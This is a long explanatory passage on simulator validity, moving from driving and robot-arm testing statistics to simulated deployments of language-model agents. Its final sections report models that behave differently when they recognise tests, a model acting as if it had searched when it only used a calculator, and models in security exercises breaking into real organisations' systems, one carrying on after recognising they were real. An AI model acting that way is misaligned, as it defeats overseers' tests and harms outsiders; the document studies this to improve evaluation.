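A simulator can have one kind of validity for one measure but not for another. *Comparing treatment effects of oral THC on simulated and on-the-road driving performance* reports an experiment in which drivers took either dronabinol, a medical form of the active ingredient in cannabis, or a placebo. The table shows the average results for the placebo and the higher dose, 20 milligrams.

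| Measure | On the road | In the simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Weaving within the lane, in centimetres | 19.6 with placebo, 22.1 with the drug | 20.3 with placebo, 23.3 with the drug |
| Delay in following the lead car's speed changes, in seconds | 2.75 with placebo, 3.20 with the drug | 2.29 with placebo, 2.73 with the drug |
| Strength of the driver's response to those changes | 1.22 with placebo, 1.30 with the drug | 1.01 with placebo, 0.99 with the drug |

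The weaving figures are similar on the road and in the simulator, which supports absolute validity. The delay was almost half a second shorter in the simulator, so a human model fitted to the simulator would react too early. The higher dose lengthened the delay by about the same amount in both settings, but this relative agreement did not hold for the lower dose of 10 milligrams, which added 0.95 seconds on the road and only 0.12 in the simulator. The strength of the response changed slightly, in opposite directions in the two settings. The study found no significant difference between road and simulator in the drug's effect on any of these measures, but the car-following comparisons seem to rest on only about a dozen drivers.

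Reviews find more support for relative than for absolute validity. *The Drives for Driving Simulation*, a review of other reviews, found that most of the reviews that addressed the question reported a significant link between simulator and on-road performance. Several also noted a lack of data on absolute validity, and one noted a lack of evidence that the same driver gets the same result twice. *Correspondence between Simulator and On-Road Drive Performance*, which concerns older drivers, describes absolute validity as limited. *Beyond Basics* cites early support for relative validity from a study by Meuleners and Fraser, in which 47 people drove a set route both on the road and in a simulator.

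*Beyond Basics* uses a common definition of absolute validity, the absence of statistical differences between simulated and real behaviour. This is a problem for safety because a small study can miss a large difference. Plomin and colleagues found no significant difference in how engaged people felt in the three settings, but calculated that their test had only a 27% chance of detecting a difference of the size they observed. To support a safety distance, engineers should decide beforehand how large an error they can tolerate, perhaps 5 centimetres, and test enough people to show that the difference is smaller than that.

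### What changes over weeks of use

After a month at the cell, a worker may trust the arm more, watch it less and know which steps they can skip. They may also disable a safeguard that keeps interrupting the work. None of the experiments described here followed people at work for weeks. Dallas and colleagues' procedure took two hours, and Plomin and colleagues observed a single tour of five paintings.

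Even in such short sessions, people adapt. In Plomin and colleagues' study, the distance participants kept in the headset approached the real-world distance within a few paintings. Trust did not change significantly over Dallas and colleagues' three 15-minute trials, though one participant became more cautious, recalling that "in the beginning, I was relying on them too much". Trust could plausibly grow over weeks, but these results don't establish that it does.

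The evidence for the other changes is weaker still. Zhao and colleagues are concerned that test drivers pay less attention as a car improves. This is a reason to expect similar lapses in people working beside a reliable robot arm, but it isn't a measurement of them. The shortcuts in Huck and colleagues' simulated routines come from a list of possible errors rather than from observations in a factory.

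In *Human-Robot Collaboration*, Behrens and Pliske (2019) expect collaborative robots to reduce people's impulse to bypass guards, because the robots don't restrict access to the work area. They offer no data to support this. Collaborative robots could also increase the impulse, since a scanner that stops the arm twenty times a shift gives workers a reason to cover it.

A factory could measure some of these changes with equipment it already has. If the safety scanner logged each operator's closest approach on every shift for three months, engineers could see whether the distance shrinks. The controller could log every override of a safeguard, and a camera could count skipped steps. Attention would be harder to measure, because a worker can stand in the right place while looking elsewhere.

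Without such records, a test with newly trained operators supports claims only about newly trained operators. The network in the sorting cell also changes over those weeks, so early tests don't cover an experienced worker paired with a well-taught network.

### Learned models and the seconds before an accident

A model learned from recordings could in principle include experienced workers, their shortcuts and their lapses, if the recordings contain them. Research on road users shows how hard it is to tell whether such a model has learned the right behaviour. *Beyond RMSE* (2022) examined three models trained on NGSIM, a set of highway traffic recordings. The researchers first confirmed that the recordings contain certain patterns of human behaviour, then looked for the same patterns in the models' predicted movements.

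The models reproduced some simple patterns, such as that the car ahead on the approach to a merging point usually passes it first. They did poorly on courtesy lane changes, in which a driver moves over to make room for someone else, and on lane changes that drivers make to keep an advantage. The researchers concluded that the models did not perform adequately even in this restricted setting. Newer models may do better, but the test is still useful because a low average error would not have revealed these failures.

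Learned models of workers may also be trained on very few people. A camera above a highway records a new driver every few seconds, while a camera above a robot cell may record the same three operators all year. A model trained on those three may be accurate for them but wrong for the next person hired.

The usual measure of average error is the root-mean-square error, the RMSE of the title. If $x_i$ is the real position of an operator's hand at moment $i$ and $\hat{x}_i$ is the predicted one, then over $n$ moments

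$$\text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\hat{x}_i - x_i)^2}.$$

Suppose engineers record 10,000 seconds of work, and in 10 of those seconds the operator's hand is in the arm's path. One model is off by 5 centimetres in ordinary work and by 60 centimetres in the 10 dangerous seconds, which gives it an RMSE of 5.3 centimetres. Another model is off by 5.5 centimetres throughout, so it scores slightly worse, although it is far more accurate in the dangerous seconds. Training to minimise the RMSE would favour the first model.

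Averaging can even produce behaviour that no real person shows. Suppose that when the arm swings unexpectedly, half of operators pull their hand back 30 centimetres and the other half reach 30 centimetres forward to save a falling part. The single prediction with the lowest RMSE is that the hand stays where it is. If the arm passes just in front of that position, the simulated hand is safe every time, while half of the real operators reach into the arm's path. A model that predicts a range of movements with a probability for each can avoid this error, but engineers still have to check that those probabilities are accurate for emergencies.

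They could start by scoring the dangerous seconds separately, but few occur in ordinary work. Researchers can create many more in virtual reality, where they can swing a virtual robot arm at someone as often as they like. The comparisons described above don't establish that people react to a swinging virtual arm as they would to a real one, because the robots in those comparisons guided visitors, patrolled buildings or did ordinary work.

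Engineers could use the pain limits to partly check this. They could pad a real robot arm, keep its force well below the pain threshold of even sensitive people, and have it move unexpectedly near volunteers who have agreed to the test. Repeating the movement in a headset would show whether people pull back equally fast and in the same direction. The volunteers would know that the real arm couldn't hurt them, so they might still react differently from a worker beside an arm at full speed.

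## Combining many simulated runs with a few real ones

A factory might run a few hundred physical tests of its robot cell, with a dummy hand on the belt, and millions of simulated ones. The physical tests are too few to estimate precisely how often the arm comes too close to the hand, and the simulated ones contain the simulator's errors. If the engineers run some scenarios both physically and in simulation, they can measure the simulator's average error and subtract it from the simulated result.

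### Correcting the simulated average

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed this method for scientists who have a few careful measurements and a large number of predictions from a machine-learning system. In robot testing, each simulated run serves as a prediction of the real one. The estimate is the average of many simulated runs plus the average difference between the real and simulated results in the pairs:

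$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\tilde{z}_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i - z_i).$$

Here $y_i$ is the real result in pair $i$, $z_i$ is the simulated result in the same pair, and $\tilde{z}_j$ is the result of one of the $N$ additional simulated runs. Each is 1 for a violation of the safety distance and 0 otherwise. The variance of the estimate is approximately

$$\frac{\sigma_z^2}{N} + \frac{\sigma_{y-z}^2}{n},$$

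where $\sigma_z^2$ is the variance of the simulated results and $\sigma_{y-z}^2$ is the variance of the differences.

Suppose 4% of 10,000 simulated runs violate the safety distance. In 200 pairs of real and simulated runs, the engineers find 12 real violations and 8 simulated ones, and in 6 pairs both runs violate the distance. The violation rate in the pairs is 6% for real runs and 4% for simulated ones. Adding this difference of 2 percentage points to the 4% from the 10,000 simulated runs gives a corrected estimate of 6%.

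The real runs alone also give 6%, but less precisely. The real and simulated verdicts differ in 8 of the 200 pairs, so the differences have a variance of $8/200 - 0.02^2 = 0.0396$. The variance of the real results is $0.06 \times 0.94 = 0.0564$. The standard errors are

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.0396}{200}+\frac{0.0384}{10{,}000}} \approx 1.4 \text{ points} \quad\text{and}\quad \sqrt{\frac{0.0564}{200}} \approx 1.7 \text{ points}.$$

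Without the simulator, the engineers would need about 280 real tests, 40% more, to get the same precision. Another million simulated runs would improve the precision by almost nothing, because 98% of the remaining variance comes from the pairs.

The combined estimate is better because it accounts for whether the 200 scenarios were typical. Suppose they had produced 11 simulated violations instead of 8. The simulated rate on those scenarios would be 5.5%, compared with 4% over 10,000 runs, which suggests that the engineers happened to draw harder scenarios than usual. The corrected estimate would then be 4% + (6% − 5.5%) = 4.5%. The real runs alone would still give 6%, since nothing in them shows that the draw was unlucky.

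### When the simulator makes the estimate worse

The gain depends on how often the real and simulated verdicts match within each pair, not on the totals. If only 2 scenarios had produced both a real and a simulated violation, the totals would still be 12 and 8, but the verdicts would differ in 16 pairs. The standard error would then be 2.0 points, and the engineers would do better to ignore the simulator. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) describes a check that compares only overall failure rates, such as near misses in 3.4% of road scenarios and 2.9% of simulated ones. That check would give the same result for the good simulator and the bad one, because their totals are the same.

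*PPI++* (2023) removes the danger by weighting the simulated results, using the data to choose the weight. A weight of 0 ignores the simulator, so with a well-chosen weight and enough data, the estimate is never less precise than one from the real runs alone. In the original example, the best weight is about 0.7, and the pairs then give as much precision as about 50% more real tests would, instead of 40%. With only two shared violations, the best weight is about 0.2 and the gain is 3%.

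Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, derive how much the best weight can achieve. If $\rho$ is the correlation between real and simulated results, the variance is

$$\frac{\sigma_y^2}{n}\left(1 - \frac{N}{N+n}\,\rho^2\right).$$

With unlimited simulated runs, the share of real tests saved approaches $\rho^2$. Saving half of them takes a correlation of 0.71, and saving 90% takes 0.95.

For rare failures, $\rho^2$ is approximately the share of real failures that the simulator reproduces multiplied by the share of simulated failures that also occur in the real runs. A paired test measures both shares. In the example, this gives $6/12 \times 6/8 = 0.375$, close to the exact value of 0.35. A simulator that reproduces half of the rare failures therefore can't save more than about half of the real tests, however many times the engineers run it.

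### What the pairs must represent

The correction works however inaccurate the simulator is, but only if the pairs and the additional simulated runs are all random draws from the population of scenarios that the safety claim covers.

Retesting only the simulated failures breaks this rule. In an earlier example, 20 of 1,000 simulated scenarios were unsafe, and 15 of those 20 were also unsafe in the real cell. Putting these numbers into the formula gives 2% + (75% − 100%) = −23%, an impossible rate. Production logs can cause the same error less obviously if the controller saves only the runs that ended in a protective stop. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that real data collection often favours interesting or safety-critical scenarios, a bias their analysis does not account for.

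A correction also applies only to the conditions of the real tests, so if the engineers used a dummy hand, the correction can't account for how workers react to the arm.

### Failures too rare to appear in the pairs

Suppose the simulator correctly reproduces one kind of violation that happens in one run out of 10,000, but never reproduces another kind that happens in one run out of 1,000. There is an 80% chance that 200 pairs will contain no violation of either kind. In that case, the measured correction and its estimated variance are both zero. After 10 million simulated runs, the formula gives a rate of 0.01%, with a 95% interval of less than 0.001 percentage points on either side, although the true rate is 0.11%.

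The error lies in treating a variance of zero in 200 pairs as proof that the simulator misses nothing. Every real violation is either one that the simulator also shows or one that it misses, so

$$p_{\text{real}} \le p_{\text{sim}} + p_{\text{missed}}.$$

If 200 pairs contain no missed violation, the $3/n$ rule gives an upper limit of about 1.5% on $p_{\text{missed}}$. The upper limit on the real rate is therefore also about 1.5%, and more simulation can't lower it. Lowering the limit on $p_{\text{missed}}$ to one in a million would take 3 million pairs, so the simulator doesn't reduce the number of real tests needed here.

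Some versions of the method avoid the false precision by assuming only that each result lies between 0 and 1, rather than that the errors follow a bell curve. Their intervals stay wide when the pairs contain no failures. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* also warns against relying on sample averages when failures are rare. It proposes a Bayesian alternative, but only as future work.

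### Savings on robot arms and cars

*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of the correction on two control policies for a robot arm that picks up and places objects. The first policy had learned from 200 demonstrations to put a tomato on a plate, and the researchers tested it on about 120 other objects, mostly toy kitchen items. The second was π₀, a general-purpose robot model that they had trained further to put seven objects in a box. Runs scored from 0 for no grasp to 1 for complete success. Each estimate used 60 pairs and several hundred or more additional simulated runs.

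The driving tests in *Sim2Val* used a simulator to reconstruct recorded drives and replay them with the same driving software. Luo and colleagues also tested how closely a four-legged robot followed speed commands.

| Test | Pairs | Correlation | Real tests saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm trained on a tomato, other objects | 60 | 0.72 | Over 25% |
| Arm with π₀, four starting positions | 60 | 0.59 | Over 20% |
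| Arm with π₀, three easier starting positions | 60 | −0.05 | None |
| Car at intersections, closest distance to another vehicle | 138 | 0.995 | 83% |
| Four-legged robot, error in speed | 200 | 0.07 | 0.3% |

The second and third rows use the same robot and simulator, but the third leaves out one starting position. That position was harder both in reality and in simulation, which probably accounts for most of the agreement in the second row. At the three easier positions, π₀ did well with most objects, and the simulator could not predict the small remaining differences. A robot cell that is nearly ready for use may resemble the third row, since almost every run will be safe.

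The guarantee behind the robot-arm intervals assumes that the additional simulated objects come from the same population as the real ones. Badithela and colleagues took the simulated objects from a library of more than 2,100 digital objects, because there is no large collection of real objects with matching digital models. They removed objects with no real counterpart, but the remaining difference between the library and the real set could bias the estimate.

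The car result is the most impressive, since without the simulator Luo and colleagues would have needed 807 recorded drives through intersections instead of 138. But other vehicles in a reconstructed scene start in their real positions, which probably largely determine how close the car gets to them. The estimate is also an average, roughly 10 metres, which is little help in judging how often the car comes within half a metre of someone. Luo and colleagues say their method does not cover such extreme cases.

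For the four-legged robot, Luo and colleagues tried to strengthen the weak correlation by training a small network to predict the real error from the simulated error and the speed command. The correlation rose to about 0.6, but training the network used 40 of the 200 pairs, and the variance fell by only 6% overall. They write that the same precision would otherwise have taken 38% more real tests. That figure seems to leave out the pairs used for training, since a 6% fall in variance is equivalent to only about 6% more tests.

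Luo and colleagues calculate their intervals using a variance estimated from the pairs, which can be too low when there are few pairs. Badithela and colleagues compared two simulator settings and found that such intervals could contain the true value less often as they added simulated runs. Their own intervals don't depend on an estimated variance in this way, so they are the safer choice for a safety case with only 60 pairs.

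An inaccurate simulator can still be useful here. *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates* (2026) points out that the best simulator for Badithela and colleagues' method is one whose error is the same in every run. If the missing camera delay made every simulated gap between person and arm exactly 21 centimetres too wide, the engineers could find the error from the pairs and subtract it. They should record the distances, because if they recorded only "safe" or "unsafe", the same error would change the verdict only in close cases and so look irregular.

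### Learned video models as simulators

Building digital copies of objects and tuning their physics takes a lot of work. Some researchers instead train a neural network, called a learned world model, on video and robot data to predict what the cameras will show each time the robot moves. The policy under test chooses a movement, the network generates the next images, and the policy uses them to choose its next movement.

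*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Gemini Robotics Team, Google DeepMind, 2025) reports the largest comparison of simulated and real runs discussed here. The team adapted Veo 2, a video generator, to a two-armed robot and used it to test eight versions of a control policy on five tasks. In the ordinary tests, people judged eight-second runs from 80 combinations of scene and instruction, both in generated video and on the real robot. The study included more than 1,600 real trials, counting those with unfamiliar objects and backgrounds. The simulator ranked the eight versions accurately, but success rates were lower in simulation than on the real robot.

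The team also used the simulator to look for hazards. They edited images to add a hazard, such as a person's hand near a block, and told the robot, "Quick, grab the red block!" In the generated video, the gripper touched the hand. In another scene, the robot closed a laptop with scissors lying on it. Both behaviours recurred when the team rebuilt the scenes with real props. This supports using video models to find hazards, but the team doesn't report what share of the simulated hazards recurred, so the false alarm rate is unknown. The generated video also had faults that matter for contact with a hand, such as an object appearing from nowhere while the gripper was handling another.

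Other video models make tasks look too easy. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) compares three policies on three tasks and finds higher scores in both of its world models than on the real robot, though with only five real runs for each policy and task. *DreamTrue* (2026) finds that some models show the robot completing the task even after a failed grasp, which is one way scores can end up too high. In a safety test, a similar tendency could make a model show the arm stopping just short of the operator because most of the training videos end well.

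### Correct rankings and wrong rates

Suppose three policies fail in 1%, 2% and 4% of real runs, and in 10%, 20% and 40% of simulated runs. The simulator ranks the policies correctly, and the correlation between real and simulated rates is 1, but every simulated rate is ten times too high. Even so, *GigaWorld-1* (2026), a guide to building world models for testing robots, uses the correlation between real and predicted success rates as its central measure.

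*Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports the highest correlation with real results among these studies, 0.983, for six policies in 90 matched sessions each. Its world model received the first image and the policy's whole sequence of actions, so the policies apparently did not react to the generated images, which makes the test easier than a closed-loop one.

The world model in *PrimeSim* (2026) ranked eight policies correctly, and its success rates were off by 2.8 points on average. A competing model had a correlation of 0.91 but underestimated the best policy's 85% success rate by 18.3 points, which put its failure rate at 33% instead of 15%. Both models were compared with a conventional simulator, so their errors relative to real runs could be larger.

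Even an average error of 2.8 points is too large for most safety claims. A policy that fails once in 1,000 runs and one that fails once in 10,000 have success rates of 99.9% and 99.99%, a difference of only 0.09 points. In *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026), some world models also reversed the real order of two policies when the researchers generated each video in only two steps to save computing time.

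Paired real tests can correct a world model's absolute rates, just as they can for any other simulator. The Gemini Robotics Team already had the necessary pairs for its ordinary tests. If Veo's success rates are too low by a similar amount in most scenes, a correction would remove most of the error. It would still face the same limit with rare injuries.

### Why a log cannot check the simulator it trained

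Engineers can use production logs to improve a simulator by replacing assumed camera delays and braking distances with measured ones, and by counting how often operators reach under the arm. They can also replay recorded scenes with new software, although a recorded operator won't step back if the new software moves the arm differently. Developers of world models can use the recordings as training data.

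Lambertenghi and colleagues' review of the reality gap distinguishes between the real data researchers use to build or calibrate a simulator and how they evaluate it. In the worked example, this distinction matters if the engineers adjust their simulator until it reproduces all 12 real violations in the 200 pairs with no false alarms. If the changes only fit the details of those 200 runs, the simulator still gives about 4% in new scenarios. Reusing the old pairs then gives a correction of zero, so the estimate is 4% with a standard error of only 0.2 points, even if the real rate is 6%. A new set of pairs would reveal the missing 2 points.

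The simplest solution is to set some runs aside before tuning begins. *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2023) describes a less wasteful one. The engineers could divide the 200 runs into five groups of 40, tune the simulator on four groups, measure its error on the fifth, and repeat until they have used each group once for checking. Every run contributes to both tuning and checking, but no version of the simulator is checked on a run that was used to tune it.

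The groups must also be independent, so the engineers should put all of one operator's runs in the same group. Otherwise a simulator could learn that person's habits from four groups and look accurate on the fifth.

Logs from earlier software versions can still help evaluate a new one. In *X4Val*, a follow-up to *Sim2Val*, Luo, Watson and colleagues (2026) train a network on tests of five earlier versions of a driving policy, then use its predictions to help evaluate the sixth. This reduced the variance of the estimate by 38%, equivalent to running about 60% more tests of the new version, though the experiment used a detailed simulation in place of real driving. The old tests only help train the network, and correcting its predictions still requires tests of the current version under the conditions where it will operate.

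A developer who repeatedly updates a system and tests enough bad versions will eventually pass one by luck. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (2026) therefore sets a maximum probability of wrongly approving each successive version. Its test collects production runs in batches and approves a version only if an upper bound on that version's expected safety cost falls below a threshold.

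To keep the total chance of a wrong approval below 5%, a developer could allow 2.5% for the first update and halve the allowance for each later update. To show that fewer than 1% of runs are unsafe, the developer would then need about 370 runs without a failure for the first update and about 990 for the tenth.

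## Simulated deployments of language-model agents

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model works through a task by reading messages, calling software tools and acting on the results. Agents share tasks and computer accounts with people but not a physical workspace, so they are collaborative AI systems only in a wider sense. They can still do harm, for example by cancelling the wrong order or breaking into someone else's computer. Like the engineers of the robot cell, their developers must therefore choose whether to test them on real accounts or in a simulation.

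### An imitation airline

A simulated deployment has four parts: an invented task, a simulated user, a set of imitation tools or a sealed computer, and a grader that decides whether the agent did well. τ-bench, a widely used test of customer-service agents, has all four. In one of its tasks, a customer wants a one-way flight from New York to Seattle. A second language model plays the customer, the agent looks up and changes entries in a made-up database, and software checks the database against the expected result. Each part can differ from a real airline in its own way.

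| Part | In the flight-booking test | A possible error |
|---|---|---|
| Task | A written request and the airline's rules | Real customers ask for things that nobody thought to write down |
| Simulated user | A language model that knows what the customer wants | It gives every detail at once, where a person would leave some out |
| Tools | A made-up database of flights and bookings | It never fails, while a real booking system may stop responding during a payment |
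| Grader | A comparison with the expected database | It rejects an acceptable alternative or overlooks a misleading message |

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measured the error introduced by simulated users by having 451 people and 31 language models play the customer in the same 165 tasks with the same agent. The agent failed in 36.4% of tasks with people, but in as few as 22.2% with simulated customers. The human participants wrote short messages in 29% of their turns, compared with 1% for GPT-4o, and were polite about a third as often.

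The grading software was also unreliable. Customers considered the task successful in 70.6% of the conversations it had marked as failures, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those it had passed. If both figures apply to the conversations behind the 63.6%, the software's grades would have differed from the customers' judgments almost half the time, even though the overall success rates would have been similar, at 64% for the software and 68% for the customers. Customers' judgments aren't always the right measure of safety either, since a customer may be happy with a refund that the company's rules forbid.

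A similar overall rate can also hide errors in the simulated user. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) chose 18 τ-bench tasks on which GPT-4o, an older model, had succeeded between zero and five times in five simulated runs, with an average success rate of 50%. With people in the United States, its average was 45.2%. But its success rate with them was 30.8% on the tasks that had always failed in simulation, and only 39% on those that had succeeded three times out of five. Chance probably explains part of the difference on the tasks that had always failed, because a task with a true success rate of 20% fails five times in a row about a third of the time.

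The simulated users were a worse substitute for speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE) than for speakers of Standard American English, with an average error across difficulty levels of 20.3 percentage points compared with 11.7. The agent also succeeded less often with AAVE speakers.

Simulation can help find faults before customers encounter them. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how Nubank, a digital bank, tests its customer-service agents with tools that return invented responses in the same format as the real ones. The paper reports that a batch of 100 simulated conversations took less than ten minutes and that the tests caught failed tool calls. Nubank then checks the agents with real customers, since an invented response can't show what the real system would have done.

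### When the system recognises the test

Evaluation awareness means that a model recognises it is being tested. This threatens validity differently from an ordinary reality gap. The camera delay missing from the simulated robot cell affects every run by the same mechanism, so engineers can measure the delay and add it to the simulation. An agent may change its behaviour because it notices a difference between the test and real use, even one irrelevant to the task, such as an implausible company name.

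Suppose an agent takes a harmful action in 0.1% of the tasks it believes to be tests and in 2% of all other tasks. If it recognises 90% of tests and mistakes 5% of real tasks for tests, the harmful rate is 0.29% in testing and 1.9% in production. Replacing the imitation tools with real ones might not help, because the agent could still recognise the test from the invented task.

A simulation can also make a model look less safe than it is. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) note in *EvalDetectBench* that a model may behave badly because it has worked out that nothing in a simulation has consequences. A tester who sees a harmful action then has to decide whether it is a false alarm.

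In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, reported that evaluation awareness had risen from 2% to 20.6% in one experimental training run. A summary of *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk by Apollo researcher Hobbhahn (2025), also gives 20.6% for experimental models but attributes a rate of 1–2% to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, another developer's model. The 20.6% figure is therefore better supported than the size of the rise. The rate also depends on the test. Li and colleagues cite an earlier Apollo report in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being tested in up to a third of runs.

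Later work suggests that the rise wasn't confined to one run. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026), a post that OpenAI also published, reports that reasoning about how a task is graded or overseen became more common during training to improve the abilities of o3 and newer OpenAI models, including in games and tests of ability.

### Three measurements that disagree

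Researchers in 2026 measure evaluation awareness by asking the model, reading its written reasoning, or examining its internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text).

Li and colleagues gave 12 models 746 records of tests and real use, and asked them questions about where each record came from. Their score is the chance that a model rates a random test as more test-like than a random piece of real use, so guessing gives 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model in each commercial family scored highest within that family. But a set of questions chosen for one model could lower another's score by as much as 0.08, more than half the difference between the highest and lowest scores. The ratings also depended on which company's model had produced the real conversations, and every model rated those written by Claude as less test-like. Because the questions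 themselves suggest that a record might be a test, Li and colleagues treat their result as an upper limit on how well models detect tests unprompted.

Reading a model's reasoning gives a lower limit on how often it recognises a test, because it can recognise one without mentioning it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) reports the UK AI Security Institute's tests of two successive Claude models. From Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, the share of tests the model identified when asked afterwards rose from 12.5% to 45.5%, while the share in which it mentioned being tested without being asked fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. Someone who read only the reasoning would have concluded that awareness had dropped by about four fifths. The same doubt applies to Apollo's finding, reported by the news site Forkast, that GPT-5.6 Sol stated awareness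 of being tested in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5.

Activations could in principle settle such cases. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) examined six models whose internals are public. In each, a simple calculation on the activations separated test questions from ordinary chat, scoring above 0.7 on the scale that Li and colleagues used. But the result for a given question barely predicted whether the model would mention a test, with a correlation of at most 0.19. The calculation may partly have detected the style of the questions, since a benchmark question reads differently from a chat message whether or not the model takes it for a test.

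To check such methods, Donnelly and colleagues trained a model to mark its answer with a particular symbol whenever it recognised a test, without discussing the test in its reasoning. None of the three families of methods they tried reliably predicted the symbol from the model's activations. When a prompt reminded the model of its training, the model added the symbol on nearly all questions from a multiple-choice exam but on only 5% of the requests in a common test of harmful behaviour. The experiment therefore mainly concerns the recognition of exam questions.

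### Does awareness change behaviour?

Researchers also disagree about how much it matters that a model recognizes it is being tested. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes an Anthropic experiment that altered the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to suppress its stated awareness of being tested. In some cases, the model became more likely to take harmful actions. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites studies that link stated awareness to more refusals and inflated safety scores. By contrast, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that reasoning models' statements about being tested have little effect on what they do.

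The two sets of results are compatible. Knecht and colleagues inserted or removed statements in which a model said it was being tested, but a model may still recognise a test after such a statement is removed. Altering activations changes the model's internal state more directly, but may affect more than awareness. The effect probably also varies in size between models and tests, so a developer can't assume that it is small for a new model because it was small for an old one.

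One developer has already lost a piece of evidence because of this doubt. Heidari and colleagues report that an outside evaluator declined to give an assessment of a leading model because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results would have been unreliable.

### Replaying real conversations

Developers can avoid many of the clues that a task is invented by starting from real tasks. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. OpenAI takes conversations that users had with the current model, removes identifying details, cuts each one off after a user's message, and has the new model write the next reply. A second model then grades the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Stopping after one reply avoids guessing how the user would have answered, but misses harm that builds up over several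 exchanges.

The replayed conversations were much harder to recognise as tests than traditional tests were. When asked, GPT-5.2 classified at least 98.9% of the records from every group of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. For replayed conversations, this rate and two other measures of awareness were all within a factor of 2.6 of their values for real conversations.

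OpenAI could also compare its forecasts with what happened after release, which few of the robot and car studies could do. The data came from about 1.3 million conversations across four releases. For types of disallowed content, such as sexual material, whose rate changed by at least half, replay correctly predicted the direction of the change in 92% of cases, compared with 54% for OpenAI's collection of deliberately difficult prompts. Across all 20 types of misbehaviour, replay was right 84% of the time.

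Predicting the rates themselves was harder. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues compared replay with the assumption that every rate would stay the same as the previous model's. Replay was closer for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but its average accuracy was no better. It helped mainly where the rate changed, which is when a developer most needs a warning. The team fixed these predictions before looking at the production results, but had updated the method after GPT-5.4's release, so the test was not quite an advance forecast.

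The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator but acts as if it had searched for information. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. To find the cause, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. The rates should have matched those in production, but some didn't, so the differences came from the replay environment. They estimate that with a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

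### Missing tools, private data and rare events

Tools are the hardest part to replay. If the old agent opened one file and the new agent opens another, the log contains no response to copy. Giving the new agent the real tools could cause the damage that the test is supposed to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had a language model imitate the tools for coding agents used inside OpenAI, drawing on about 120,000 records. They gave it the original conversation, a copy of the code from that moment, past tool responses and read-only access to some services. A second model then had to pick the real record from a pair. It wrongly chose the imitation 11.6% of the time without this material and 49.5% with all of it, while guessing would give 50%. This is good evidence that the imitations look real to a language model, but weaker evidence that an agent misbehaves as often with them as with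 real tools.

Privacy limits which conversations the developer can use. The ChatGPT forecasts excluded users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models, as well as temporary chats, business customers and software that calls the model directly. They also excluded conversations with attached files, for technical reasons. The forecasts are therefore weak evidence about an agent that works on a company's accounts. Old conversations also lack the requests that people will make only once a new model can fulfil them.

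Replays are unlikely to catch very rare failures, for the same reasons that road tests are. A catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a million replays. Williams and colleagues suggest importance sampling, but acknowledge that it wouldn't find a danger that arises only from a new ability.

Outsiders can replay public conversations instead. Williams and colleagues did this with WildChat, a collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 that users agreed to publish. The resulting forecasts were typically off by a factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. In 64% of cases, the WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would do better. Replayed conversations may still show signs of being a test. Li and colleagues regenerated the last nine messages of a conversation and found that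 it kept the recognisable style of the model that first produced it.

### When the simulation was not sealed

Every simulated test so far has relied on the assumption that nothing in it can cause real harm, but in 2026 that assumption failed for some agents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes security exercises in which Claude models had to find hidden information on an imitation network. The models were told that the environment was a simulation without internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company that ran the exercises, they could in fact reach the internet, and they gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations.

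Anthropic began its search after OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In Anthropic's case, the isolation was missing from the start.

In the Anthropic incidents, the models mistook reality for a test, which is the reverse of the usual problem of evaluation awareness. One model recognised that it had reached real systems and carried on. Another considered that possibility but persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation. The newest stopped once it concluded that its target was real. Anthropic warns against reading a trend into three uncontrolled cases. That caution is sensible because each model faced a different situation.

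The six runs involved were among 141,006 that Anthropic reviewed, or about one in 23,500. That rate doesn't estimate how often Claude attacks anyone in ordinary use, because the exercises told the models to break into something and ran without the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its public products. The runs do show that a test can harm outsiders who never agreed to take part. The nearest equivalent in the robot cell is a test in which the real arm reacts to a virtual operator, and someone still has to check that no real person has walked into the cell.

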